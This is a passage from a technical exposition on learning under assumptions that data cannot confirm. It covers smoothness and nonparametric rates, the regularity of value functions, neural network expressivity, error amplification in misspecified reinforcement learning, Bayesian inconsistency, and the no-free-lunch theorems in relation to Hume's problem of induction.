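These assumptions restrict the function's form across the whole space, as realizability does for a class of value functions. A modeller who has too little data to rely on smoothness in 20 dimensions therefore has to go back to making assumptions about form.

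### When the assumption is wrong

A smoothness assumption has the advantage that the estimate can still converge to the true function when the modeller sets L too low. Suppose she chooses h as above for L = 1, but the true function has slopes of up to 10. The first term of the error bound is then 100 times as large as she thinks at every sample size. It is 0.16 with 1,000 observations and 0.0016 with a million. The error still tends to zero because the window keeps shrinking as the number of observations grows.

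A fixed class that omits the true function keeps its misspecification error however much data it gets. Suppose the learner observes equally many returns from each of cells 0 to 20 of the corridor, with noise of standard deviation 0.5. It can fit a straight line to all the returns or average the returns from each cell separately, which amounts to using a window of a single cell.

| Observations | Mean squared error of the line | Mean squared error of the cell averages |
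|---|---|---|
| 210 | 0.0073 | 0.025 |
| 2,100 | 0.0051 | 0.0025 |
| 21,000 | 0.0049 | 0.00025 |

The best straight line has a mean squared misfit of 0.0049, which more data cannot reduce. But with fewer than about 970 observations, the line is still the more accurate of the two, so assuming linearity can be useful when data are scarce, even though the assumption is false.

Local averaging converges even for functions that are not smooth. A method is universally consistent if its expected error tends to that of the best possible function under every distribution of the data. According to *Rates of convergence for nearest neighbor estimators with the smoother regression function* (2011), Stone proved in 1977 that averages over the k nearest neighbors have this property. *Topics in Random Matrices and Statistical Machine Learning* (2018) gives the conditions on k. As the number of observations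 n grows, k must grow without limit, so that the noise averages out, while k/n must tend to zero, so that the neighbors become close. For example, k = √n meets both conditions, using the nearest 100 of 10,000 observations and the nearest 10,000 of 100 million.

With unlimited data, curve fitting doesn't need the true function to be smooth, because continuous functions can approximate any function with finite variance arbitrarily closely, on average over the data. For example, if inputs lie between 0 and 1, a continuous function can match a function with one jump everywhere except in a narrow strip around the jump, where few inputs fall. But this guarantee holds only on average over the distribution that produced the data, it requires labels such as returns, and it gives no rate of convergence that holds for all functions.

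Even without noise, no rate can be guaranteed for all functions. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) points out that a single method can eventually learn every noise-free classification rule, but that the class of all such rules requires arbitrarily slow rates. As in the striped worlds, for any sample size some function varies so finely that the sampled points near a new input help little in predicting its value.

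### Why data cannot confirm smoothness

Data can put a lower bound on a function's steepest slope but not an upper bound, as in Donoho's result on counting the peaks of a density. Enough data can show that a function has a slope above 2 somewhere, but a function that looks flat at every observed input may still have a spike between two of them. In the corridor, the returns from cells 0, 1 and 2 show that the steepest drop is at least 0.1, and they are consistent with a drop of 0.387 at a door between cells 9 and 10.

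Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, considers how to bound the Lipschitz constant of a simulator that can produce repeated noisy outputs at chosen inputs. He notes that no upper bound is possible unless every input has been sampled. His lower confidence bound is the smallest λ for which some function with Lipschitz constant at most λ comes close enough to the observed averages. Keslin proves that this bound converges to the true constant as randomly chosen inputs fill the space, but at any given sample size the modeller cannot tell how far below the true constant it is.

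A modeller can use the data to choose the smoothness of a fitted curve, but generally not to show how accurate the curve is. According to Cai, some methods estimate a function nearly as well as is possible when its smoothness is known. Not knowing the smoothness often increases the average error over the whole curve by no more than a constant factor, and typically increases the error at a single input by a logarithmic factor. Cai contrasts this with a 1997 result by Low on confidence intervals for the value at a single input. If an interval must be valid for rough functions as well as smooth ones, it generally has to be about as long for a smooth function as the rough ones require.

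For functions of one coordinate, the length of the shortest possible interval is proportional to n^(−β/(2β + 1)). Ignoring constants, a million observations give a length of 0.01 for Lipschitz functions (β = 1) and 0.03 for β = 1/2. Suppose the true function is Lipschitz but the modeller only knows that β is at least 1/2. Her estimate may be about as accurate as if she knew the function was Lipschitz, but a valid interval around it still has a length of about 0.03. This is because a rough function can have a narrow bump at the input in question, too small for the noisy data to reveal, so the interval has to include the height of that bump even if the true function doesn't have one.

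*Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression* (2016) applies this to the choice of a bound M on a function's derivative. It explains that no method can estimate M from the data and keep its intervals valid for all the functions considered, and that methods that appear to avoid choosing M choose it implicitly. The paper reanalyzes a study of Head Start, an American preschool program. The study compared counties just above and below a cutoff for help with applying for funds, and found a large and significant effect on child mortality. When M bounds the second derivative, the uncertainty is much larger than the study reported, unless M is so small that the curves are nearly straight.

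*Optimal inference in a class of regression models* (2015) suggests comparing a lower bound on the smoothness constant with the constant the modeller assumed. If the bound is larger, the data have refuted her assumption.

Some assumptions about shape allow intervals that adapt to the unknown smoothness. Cai gives the example of functions that never increase. For such a function, the average of the true values just to the left of x is at least f(x), and the average just to the right is at most f(x). The two averages therefore bound f(x) however rough the function is, and they are close together when it is smooth. But the modeller must know that the function never increases, and cannot verify that from a sample either.

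### Neighbors as near-replicates

A modeller who assumes that f is smooth can use that assumption to test others. The lack-of-fit test requires repeated observations at the same input, which continuous inputs never provide. But if f is Lipschitz with constant L, its values at two inputs a distance h apart differ by at most Lh. Half the squared difference between their labels is then, in expectation, between the noise variance σ² and σ² + L²h²/2, so when h is small the pair is nearly as good as two observations at the same input.

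Suppose distance in the corridor is continuous, so that the true value is 0.9^x for any x from 0 to 20, and the learner has 2,000 noisy returns at inputs 0.01 apart, with no input repeated. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 (variance 0.0025). If the slope is assumed to be at most 0.11, estimating the variance from the differences between neighboring returns overstates it by less than 0.000001 on average. The modeller can therefore estimate the noise variance from the data to within about 0.0002. The best straight line has an expected squared error of about 0.0065 on new returns. At least 0.0038 of this cannot be noise, so the line is wrong.

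The test relies on the slope limit, so it uses one unverified assumption to check another. If the true value also had a fine ripple that changed sign from each input to the next, the differences between neighbors would include it, and the modeller would count it as noise.

It also works much better in one dimension than in many. Suppose there are 10,000 random inputs, each with 20 coordinates between 0 and 1. An input's nearest neighbor is then usually more than 0.7 away. With L = 1, the term L²h²/2 is about 0.25, as large as the variance of a fair coin flip, so the modeller could not distinguish pure noise from a function with no noise.

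Other tests use the same idea. *Induced replication and the assessment of models* (2026) treats the unknown part of a regression function as constant within short intervals, so that the observations in each interval act as replicates. It bounds the error this introduces when the unknown part is Hölder continuous. *A goodness-of-fit test for regression models with spatially correlated errors* (2024) compares a parametric curve with a local fit and rejects the parametric form if the two are too far apart. The result depends on the width of the window used for the local fit, and the paper describes choosing this width for such tests as an open problem.

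### Whether value functions are smooth

For a value function, smoothness depends on the environment, and there are conditions that guarantee it. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) assumes that, for every action, the reward has a Lipschitz constant L_r and the next states have a constant κ. The second part means that from two states a distance 1 apart, the same action leads to distributions over next states that are at most κ apart. The distance between the distributions is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If γκ is below 1, V* is Lipschitz with a constant of at most

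L_r / (1 − γκ).

*A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) proves a bound of this form by applying Bellman updates repeatedly, starting from the zero function, whose Lipschitz constant is 0. If a function has Lipschitz constant K, its update has a constant of at most L_r + γκK. The constants after successive updates are therefore at most L_r, then L_r(1 + γκ), and so on, and these values approach the bound.

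The bound can be very loose. If the only action in the corridor is a step towards the exit, neighboring cells lead to neighboring cells, so κ = 1. The reward is 1 at cell 0 and 0 at cell 1, so L_r = 1. With γ = 0.9, the bound on the slope is 10, but the value drops by at most 0.1 between neighboring cells. The theorem therefore does not justify the limit of 0.1 used earlier, and a limit of 10 rules out no function on the cells with values between 0 and 1.

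With the locked door, the same step moves an agent in cell 9 to cell 8 but leaves an agent in cell 10 where it is. Two states a distance 1 apart lead to states a distance 2 apart, so κ = 2 and γκ = 1.8. The condition fails, and the value function does have a jump. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) identifies abrupt changes in the set of available actions between nearby states as another possible source of jumps.

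The value function of a fixed policy can also jump because the policy's actions change abruptly between neighboring states. For example, the corridor policy that walks to the exit only from cells 0 to 10 has a value that drops to 0 at cell 11, even though V* is smooth. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) therefore includes the policy's Lipschitz constant in its condition for V^π.

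When nearby trajectories separate faster than discounting shrinks the rewards, the value function can be extremely rough. Harder and Peitz (2024), in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*, study a fixed policy in a bounded state space with a Lipschitz reward, where the distance between two trajectories grows by at most a factor of κ per step. If κ is below 1/γ, the value function is Lipschitz. If it is above 1/γ, the value function is still Hölder continuous, but the guaranteed exponent is only

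β = ln(1/γ) / ln κ.

For γ = 0.9 and κ = 2, the exponent is 0.15. Even in one dimension, reducing the squared error tenfold takes about 20,000 times as much data for the worst functions with this exponent, compared with 32 times as much for a Lipschitz function.

*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) gives an example of how the roughness arises. The state is a number between −1 and 1, and the cost at each step is its distance from 0. Suppose the policy doubles the state at every step until it reaches 1 or −1, where it stays. If the state starts at exactly 0, it never moves, so the total cost is 0. If it starts at 0.001, it reaches 1 after ten steps, and the total discounted cost with γ = 0.9 is 3.9, out of a possible 10. Even starting at 0.000001 gives a total of 1.4.

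The roughness can extend to every point. Harder and Peitz cite the system in which a state x between 0 and 1 gives a reward of x and leads to 4x(1 − x). Its value function is not differentiable at any point when γ is at least 1/2. They also prove that adding a little normally distributed noise to each step makes the value functions of such systems differentiable, provided the reward is bounded and differentiable. However, by their formula the slope could be proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so the function may still be very steep when the noise is small.

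Standard control tasks can also have nonsmooth value functions. Han and Yang (2023), in *On the Nonsmooth Geometry and Neural Approximation of the Optimal Value Function*, study a pendulum that a motor must swing up from any position and balance upright at the lowest total cost. They prove that the optimal value function has no well-defined slope where the pendulum hangs straight down. If it had one, there would be a single best action there, but by symmetry swinging left is as good as swinging right. They conjecture from numerical evidence that the function also has jumps when the motor's force is limited. Despite this, a simple neural network trained on 50 values of the optimal function was enough to swing the pendulum up from any position.

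If Q* is smooth, a learner that has only separate tuples can also do without Bellman completeness. Suppose it replaces the least-squares fit in Fitted Q-Iteration with a local average over a window of width h. Let e be the largest gap between its current estimate and Q*. A Bellman update reduces this gap to at most γe, and averaging cannot make it larger. Averaging changes Q* by at most Lh, so the new gap is at most γe + Lh, apart from sampling error. Over many rounds, it settles at or below Lh/(1 − γ), which is 0.1 when γ = 0.9 and Lh = 0.01. But the learner needs data close to every state and action, which is infeasible in 20 dimensions.

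### Networks that can approximate anything

People who use neural networks sometimes regard realizability as a harmless assumption. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, so if Q* is continuous, the network's function class contains a function close to it. The class is also nearly complete if Bellman updates are continuous, because the network can approximate those too.

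One difficulty is how large the network must be. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) constructs an environment whose states are numbers between 0 and 1. Each step deletes the first binary digit after the point, and the agent earns a reward of about 1 if that digit was 1. The agent can also flip a digit H places along for a small penalty, where H = 1/(1 − γ). The best action depends on whether digit H + 1 of the current state is 0, and that digit changes about 2^(H+1) times as the state increases from 0 to 1. That is about 2,000 times for γ = 0.9 and 10^30 times for γ = 0.99.

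Dong and colleagues prove that a piecewise linear policy needs exponentially many pieces in H to get even 92% of the best possible reward. A network with a fixed number of layers can have that many pieces only if its width also grows exponentially. The rules of the environment, by contrast, have at most three linear pieces per action, so a network could represent them easily. The proof does not rule out deeper networks, since the number of possible pieces grows exponentially with the number of layers. But in experiments on constructed and randomly generated environments of this kind, standard algorithms did not reach the optimal reward even with sufficient samples.

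A network large enough to approximate every function reduces the approximation error, but many different functions can still fit the data, and the training procedure determines which of them the learner gets. For example, a network built from the common ReLU units computes a piecewise linear function, which continues as a straight line beyond its last bend. If training on cells 0 to 2 of the corridor puts no bends beyond cell 2, the network's prediction for cell 20 lies on that line.

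The training procedure's bias toward certain functions therefore takes over the role of the function class. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites experiments in which deep networks learned simple patterns first, and other work suggesting that the functions networks compute in practice are far less complex than the theoretical maximum. A bias toward simple functions works well when the true function is simple in the same sense, but by the no-free-lunch theorem it must fail on some other function.

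Convergence results lead to the same conclusion. *On the universal consistency of an over-parametrized deep neural network estimate* (2022) proves that a certain kind of large network trained by gradient descent is universally consistent, as nearest-neighbor averaging is. *Statistically guided deep learning* (2025) shows that a trained network achieves Stone's rate for smooth functions, apart from an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. No method can beat Stone's rate over the whole class, so the network still needs about 10^11 times as much data for a tenfold improvement on Lipschitz functions of 20 coordinates.

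Networks can learn much faster when the function has extra structure. *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026) describes two such cases. The function may be a composition of simpler functions that each take only a few inputs, or the inputs may lie on a surface with few dimensions. In both cases the rate of learning depends on the smaller number of dimensions. A modeller who expects a network to learn from a realistic sample in 20 dimensions is therefore assuming some such structure.

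The choice of activation function can also affect how fast the error falls. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows that when ReLU networks are fitted by least squares to n samples with d input coordinates, the largest error at any input can fall as slowly as n^(−1/(d+1)), however smooth the true function is. With 20 coordinates, halving that error can take two million times as much data. Networks with smooth activation functions can achieve a faster rate when the true function is composed of simpler parts. Both kinds of network can approximate any continuous function, so the difference in rates must come from something other than which functions they can approximate in the limit.

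## What goes wrong when the assumption is false

In ordinary regression, a function class that is slightly wrong does only slight harm. Suppose the class consists of all linear functions of d features, and its best member is never off by more than ε. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, note that least squares with n observations then has an average squared error on the order of

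d/n + ε².

With 100 features and ε = 0.01, the two terms are equal at a million observations. More data hardly help after that, but the learner's error stays close to that of the best member of its class. A learner that has to compute values from separate tuples, or find the best of many actions, can have a much larger error than the best member.

### How value learning multiplies the error

Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023), in *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, measure the effect of misspecification with the approximation factor. This is the error of the function learned with unlimited data, divided by the misspecification error, which is the error of the best function in the class. If the best function is off by 0.5 and the learned function is off by 2, the factor is 4. In regression, a factor of 1 is achievable.

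An example shows how the factor can exceed 1 when the data are tuples. An entrance state gives a reward of 1 and leads to a dead end, which gives 0 and leads back to itself. The two states look the same to the learner, so its class contains only constants. The true values are 1 and 0, and the best constant, 0.5, is off by 0.5. Suppose γ = 0.9 and 99% of the tuples start at the entrance. To the learner, the data then look as if they come from one state that always leads back to itself and gives a reward of 1 in 99% of cases.

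A process with only one state and a random reward would produce the same data. Its value is 0.99/(1 − 0.9) = 9.9, and the class contains that constant, so a learner that gives any other answer is wrong in a world where its class is realizable. But in the world with the dead end, that answer has an error of 9.9, which makes the factor 19.8. No number of tuples would reveal the mistake, but complete trajectories would reveal it immediately, because each shows at most a single 1 followed by zeros.

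Amortila and colleagues use pairs of processes like these, with the same data but different values, to prove limits on the factors any method can achieve for linear classes and a single fixed policy. The table gives the best possible factors, in most cases only up to a constant and for the hardest problems of each kind.

| States in the data | What the learner sees | Factor for the average error on the data | Factor for the largest error anywhere |
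|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly not all | features or states | √(1 + (γp/s)²) | 1 + (1 + γ)/a |
| All | features only | √(1 + (γp/s)²) | 2/(1 − γ) |
| All | the states themselves | 1 | 1 |

The number p measures how much one step of the process can magnify an error that is small on the data. In the example, a function that is 1 at the dead end and 0 at the entrance has a root-mean-square size of 0.1 on the data. The process moves to the dead end in one step from either state, so the function's expected value after that step is 1 everywhere, and p is 10. The numbers s and a measure how close the learner's equations are to having no unique solution, each with a different scaling of the features. Both are 0.1 in the example, so the formulas in the first row give 90 and 20.

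The factor is 90 because the dead end makes up only 1% of the data. The best constant, 0.99, has a typical error of 0.1 across the data, while the answer 9.9 has a typical error of 8.9. If the dead end made up 0.01% of the data, the factor would be 900.

These equations come from least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD), which looks for a member of the class that best fits its own Bellman update. LSTD can fail even when the learner can tell the states apart. In the earlier two-state example of divergence, A leads to B, B leads back to itself, and the class assigns w to A and 2w to B. Suppose A gives a reward of 0.1 instead of 0. The true values are then 0.1 and 0, and the best member of the class is off by 0.067. But if A makes up 33% of the data, LSTD gives w = 8.25, which makes the estimated value of B 16.5. If A makes up exactly one third of the data, the LSTD equation has no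 solution.

Amortila and colleagues describe a method that avoids this problem when the data include every state. It treats all states with the same features as one state, estimates the rewards and transitions of this smaller process, and computes its value function. The method achieves the factor of 2/(1 − γ), but it needs more data as the number of distinct feature vectors grows.

The factor of 1 in the last row also depends on unlimited data, because the learner has to see every state often enough to work out where it leads. Unlimited data would also allow a factor of 1 when the data come from the evaluated policy itself. But in that case, according to a 2020 result by Mou and colleagues that Amortila and colleagues cite, LSTD's larger factor is the best possible until the sample size reaches roughly the square root of the number of states. Repeated codes appear in the lottery at the same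 threshold.

### A small error that hides the best action

A different problem arises when the learner can try any action but has too many to try them all. Let ε now be the largest gap between the true values and the best linear function of d given features.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, show that even when ε is small, the learner can have to search exponentially many states. Their environment is a binary tree with H levels, in which one of the 2^(H−1) final states gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0. They assign each state a random feature vector of length 1. In enough dimensions, these vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the dot product of any two is close to 0, while that of a vector with itself is 1. If the weights at each level are the feature vector of the state on the path to the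 reward, the linear function is 1 at that state and close to 0 at all others on that level. The class therefore contains a close approximation to the true values whichever final state holds the reward.

But the features do not depend on where the reward is, so they cannot help the learner find it. Du and colleagues prove that finding a policy within 1/2 of the best takes on the order of

min(|S|, 2^H, e^(dε²/16))

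trajectories. This holds even if the learner knows every transition and the features approximate the value functions of all policies to within ε.

Lattimore and colleagues reduce the construction to a single step, which is like guessing the code to a lock. Suppose the lock has 2^50 (about 10^15) possible codes, and only one opens it, for a reward of 1. With about 28,000 random features, some linear function is within 0.1 of the reward for every code. If the rewards were exactly linear in these features, about 28,000 well-chosen tries would determine all the weights. With an error of 0.1, the learner has to try half the codes on average to find the one that opens the lock.

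They also prove a positive result. For any set of features, a learner can find an action whose reward is within about

2ε(1 + √(2d))

of the best, using at most 4d·ln(ln d) + 16 tries. The number of actions does not matter. With 100 features and ε = 0.008, about 630 tries are enough to come within 0.25 of the best reward.

The learner can limit its prediction error by choosing carefully which actions to try. Suppose the actions are positions from 0 to 10, and each reward can differ from a straight-line function of position by up to ε. If the learner tries positions 0 and 1 and extends the line through the two results, its prediction at 10 can differ from the underlying line by 19ε. If it tries 0 and 10 instead, its predictions in between differ by at most ε. With d features, a theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz guarantees that some choice of actions keeps this error to about √(2d) times ε or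 less.

The two results are consistent. For the lock, the positive result guarantees only a reward within about 47 of the best, which is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, explain the difference through the product ε√d, which is about 17 for the lock and 0.08 in the example with 100 features. When it is large, someone who knows nothing about the rewards can construct features that reach an error of ε. If a few features reach a very small error, they must contain information about where the rewards are.

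The results also differ in how close to the best action the learner must get. With 1,000 features, finding an action within 2ε of the best can take about 2 × 10^13 tries, while finding one within 92ε takes fewer than 8,000. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses this trade-off to study how a learner should choose the number of features. Extra features usually reduce ε, but they also increase √d, so quadrupling their number improves the guarantee only if ε falls by more than half.

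Regression avoids the problem because it measures average error. A function that predicts 0 for every code is wrong about one code in 10^15, so its average error is negligible, but it does not help the learner open the lock. After a billion tries, the chance that the learner has found the right code is one in a million. If it hasn't, the zero function still fits every observation exactly, so the learner cannot tell from the data that its class is wrong.

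For problems with many steps, Lattimore and colleagues assume a generative model and features that approximate the value functions of all policies to within ε. The learner can then find a policy whose loss is at most on the order of ε√d/(1 − γ)², using a number of samples that does not depend on the number of states. With 100 features, ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, this is about 1, and the largest possible return is 10. If γ is 0.99, it is about 100, which guarantees nothing because returns cannot exceed 100. Lattimore and colleagues believe no method can avoid the factor of 1/(1 − γ)². Li cites both lines of work as a reason to look for agnostic guarantees, since even mild misspecification can make a guarantee based on realizability fail.

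### Guarantees that require the size of the error

Some algorithms still work when the function class is wrong, but they require the size of the error as an input. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* considers a learner that maximizes its reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The penalty is 1/η times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The learner's regret is how much less penalized reward it earns over T rounds than the best policy would.

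If ζ is the largest gap between the class and the truth, the regret is at most on the order of

- ηD + ηTζ² for problems with one step
- ηH²D + ηH³Tζ² for episodes of H steps,

ignoring logarithmic factors. D measures the complexity of the class. The terms with D hardly grow with T, so their share of the loss per round shrinks towards zero. The terms with ζ² remain however long the learner continues. With η = 1 and ζ = 0.01, they come to about 0.0001 per round for one step and 0.1 per episode for ten steps, ignoring constants.

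The error appears squared because of the penalty. A small mistake about the rewards shifts the learner's policy only slightly away from the best one, and the penalized objective is almost flat near the best policy.

To obtain these bounds, the algorithms add ζ to their estimates so that they never underestimate a good action. The modeller must therefore choose ζ in advance. If the chosen value is too low, the estimates may fall below the true values and the proof no longer works. If it is too high, the bound is looser because it includes that value. A safe value is hard to get from data because test functions give only a lower bound on the misfit, and ζ is the misfit at the worst state and action rather than the average.

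The learner could instead run several copies of the algorithm with different guesses for ζ, such as 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, and gradually favor those that do best, though this works only if it learns online. The guarantee applies to every copy whose guess is at least as large as the true error.

When the set of actions is the same in every round, Lattimore and colleagues' algorithm does not need ε as an input, and supplying it would improve the bound by only a logarithmic factor. When the available actions vary with the situation, they show that LinUCB, a standard algorithm, can fail under misspecification. Their corrected version does require ε.

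### Priors that leave out the truth

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis, and updates these probabilities as data arrive. Realizability here means that the prior gives the true hypothesis a positive probability, however small. A 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins guarantees that the learner's predictions then eventually agree with the true hypothesis's predictions. If the prior gives the true hypothesis zero probability, Bayes' rule can never raise that probability.

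The learner may still settle on the nearest hypothesis it has. Suppose it believes that a coin has some fixed chance of heads, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. After h heads in n flips, its probability of heads on the next flip is

(h + 1)/(n + 2),

which is Laplace's rule of succession. If the flips actually alternate between heads and tails, this probability approaches 1/2. The learner never discovers the pattern, but no fixed chance of heads would describe the sequence better.

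Now suppose the flips come in runs of doubling length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on.

| Flips so far | Last run | Predicted chance of heads | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 heads | 0.667 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 8 tails | 0.353 | 16 heads |
| 31 | 16 heads | 0.667 | 32 tails |
| 1,023 | 512 tails | 0.334 | 1,024 heads |
| 2,047 | 1,024 heads | 0.667 | 2,048 tails |

At the end of each run, the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that will not occur in the next run. Its prediction favors the correct outcome only after about a third of that run. Since each run is longer than all the earlier ones together, this never improves. No hypothesis stays nearest either, because the share of heads keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3.

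The learner also becomes more certain over time. After 2,047 flips, its estimate of the chance of heads is 0.667 with a standard deviation of 0.01. After the next run, the estimate is 0.333, more than 30 standard deviations away. Applying Bayes' rule does not reveal the problem, because it only compares hypotheses with one another, and all of them assume independent flips. The assumption is obviously false from the sequence itself. A forecaster who always predicts a repeat of the last flip would make 10 mistakes in the first 2,047 flips, compared with about 680 for Laplace's rule.

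Misspecification can cause unjustified certainty even when the flips are independent. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give the example of a learner that considers only two hypotheses, a 20% and an 80% chance of heads, which are equally wrong because the coin is fair. Each extra head multiplies the odds in favor of 80% by 4, and each extra tail divides them by 4. An excess of 100 heads over tails is unremarkable after 10,000 flips, but it produces odds of about 10^60 to 1 in favor of 80%.

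If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, 80% is the nearer hypothesis and the learner eventually settles on it, but more slowly than if 80% were true. After 50 flips, 80% fails to fit the data better than the alternative about one time in ten, compared with less than once in 10,000 times when the true chance is 80%. In a large class, bad hypotheses are eliminated more slowly, so many more of them can fit the data best by luck.

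Grünwald and van Ommen show this in simulated linear regressions. The learner has 50 input variables and averages over models that use different numbers of them. The label depends on only four of the variables, and its mean given the inputs is a linear function that the model class contains. The class is wrong only in that its models all have equally large noise everywhere. About half of the observations are noiseless, with all inputs and the label exactly zero, and the rest are noisy.

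The learner gave most of its probability to models with far too many variables, even though the noiseless observations lie exactly on the true function and so should do no harm. Over the first 100 observations, its average squared error was about three times that of the best model in the class. It recovered only with much more data, and needed even more when the simulation had 100 variables. When the noise assumption was correct, the extra variables made no noticeable difference. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that the learner would never recover with infinitely many variables, but their experiments cannot prove this.

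They attribute the failure to Bayes' rule favouring a high probability for the observed labels, while the modeller wants a good fit to the true function. An average over many overly complex models can give the labels high probability because the models agree where all inputs are zero and disagree elsewhere. The averaged distribution is therefore narrow at the noiseless observations and wide at the noisy ones, as the data are, which no single model in the class can achieve. But the individual models fit the true function poorly, and so does the average of their predictions.

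Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, raises each model's likelihood to a power below 1, so the learner updates more cautiously. It chooses the power by checking how well the learner would have predicted each observation from the earlier ones. In the main simulations it did far better than standard Bayesian updating when the noise assumption was false and only slightly worse when it was true. They describe their setup as deliberately unfavorable and say it remains to be seen whether such failures occur in real data.

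In this case, ordinary checks would have revealed the problem. Half of the labels have no noise, which directly contradicts the assumption of equal noise. The learner also underestimated its squared error, which a held-out sample would show.

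## What can justify an assumption that data cannot confirm

Data can refute a function class but cannot confirm that it contains the true function. A skeptic can use this to argue that nobody has good reason to trust any learner. The argument has four premises:

1. Every learner that works from data alone has a bias. It succeeds on some tasks and fails on others that another learner could solve.
2. We have reason to trust a learner on a task only if we have reason to think its bias suits that task.
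3. The data cannot give us that reason, because they could look the same if the bias did not suit the task.
4. Nothing else can give us that reason either.

The first premise is the no-free-lunch theorem. The third premise is strongest in cases like the lottery without repeated codes. It is weaker when labels have little noise, because the held-out error then limits the average misfit. None of the results so far support the fourth premise, which comes from philosophy.

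### Hume and no-free-lunch

In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that we cannot justify induction, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. Pure reasoning cannot justify it, because a world in which induction fails is not contradictory. Experience cannot justify it either, because the inference from "induction has worked" to "induction will work" is itself an induction.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald regard the no-free-lunch theorems as versions of the first half of this argument. The theorems show that every learner does badly in some possible situation, so logic alone cannot prove that a learner does well. In some ways the theorems go further than Hume, who did not define induction precisely. They cover every rule that turns data into predictions, even one that always predicts the opposite of past observations. They also quantify the failure and show that another rule would have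 succeeded.

Suppose a modeller trusts linear classes because they worked in her last fifty projects. The theorems do not directly address her track record, because they are about what we can prove before seeing any evidence. Hume would reply that inferring from those fifty projects that linear classes will work in the next one needs an assumption of its own.

David Wolpert, who proved the original theorems, draws a broader lesson from them than that every learner does badly on some task. He considers priors, each of which assigns a probability to every possible labeling. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) stresses that, loosely speaking, as many priors favor learner A over learner B as favor B over A. Anyone who objects that labelings are not all equally likely in the real world therefore also has to say which ones are more likely.

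His main example compares cross-validation, which picks the method that best predicts held-out data, with anti-cross-validation, which picks the worst. Suppose there are four inputs, each labeled 0 or 1, and the learner sees three of the labels. It can predict either the more common label or the less common one for the fourth input. If all four labels are the same, cross-validation is right about the fourth and anti-cross-validation is wrong. Over all 16 possible labelings, each is wrong in 8 cases. Two of those labelings are constant, so over the other 14, cross-validation is wrong in 8 cases and anti-cross-validation in only 6.

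With 20 inputs there are about a million labelings, and cross-validation's average error on the nonconstant ones is only 0.500001. This tiny average disadvantage cancels its large advantage on the two constant ones. The cancellation matters only to someone who gives every labeling the same weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no reason to do so, and they object to equal weights on priors for the same reason. Wolpert replies to such criticism that the average is a mathematical tool and not a claim about the world. On that reading, the theorems show that no learner has an advantage without assumptions, but they don't establish the skeptic's conclusion that no assumption is reasonable.

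### Algorithms that take the class as an input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald begin their own reply to the skeptic by distinguishing learners that use only data from algorithms that also take a function class as input. An algorithm of the second kind has no fixed bias to justify, so we can ask instead whether it makes good use of whatever class it is given.

Their example is empirical risk minimization, which picks the member of the class with the fewest mistakes in the sample. For a finite class F and n independent examples, its expected error rate exceeds that of the best member by at most

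√(ln|F| / (2n)).

With a million candidates and 10,000 examples, this is 2.6 percentage points. If the best candidate is wrong on 10% of inputs and the worst on 90%, the method has an expected error rate of at most 12.6%. The opposite method, which picks the candidate with the most mistakes, has an expected error rate of at least 87.4%. Both limits hold for every distribution of the data. This is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem because, under most labelings of a huge set of inputs, every candidate is wrong on about half of them, so the best and worst candidates have almost the same error rate.

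This justification does not require realizability. Sterkenburg and Grünwald take the assumption behind a class to be that some member has an error rate far enough below 1/2 to be useful. They still assume that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, and they say that an algorithm's justification is always relative to the kind of learning problem it was designed for.

In the two-state example, Fitted Q-Iteration diverged even though its function class contained the true value function. A modeller who has good reason to believe that Q* is in F therefore also needs reason to believe that conditions such as completeness and coverage hold before she can trust the algorithm.

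Sterkenburg and Grünwald also point out that their distinction is hard to apply to deep learning, where the training procedure partly plays the role of the class.

### Whether this only moves the question

The skeptic can now ask what justifies the choice of class, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that their reply does not answer this. A modeller may defend a class by citing earlier findings, but those findings also rested on assumptions that need justification, and so on without end. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that tracing the justification back soon leads outside machine learning, since scientists and engineers usually reached the earlier findings by other means. The question of what ultimately justifies a learner's output is then Hume's original problem of induction, which the no-free-lunch theorems make neither easier nor harder.

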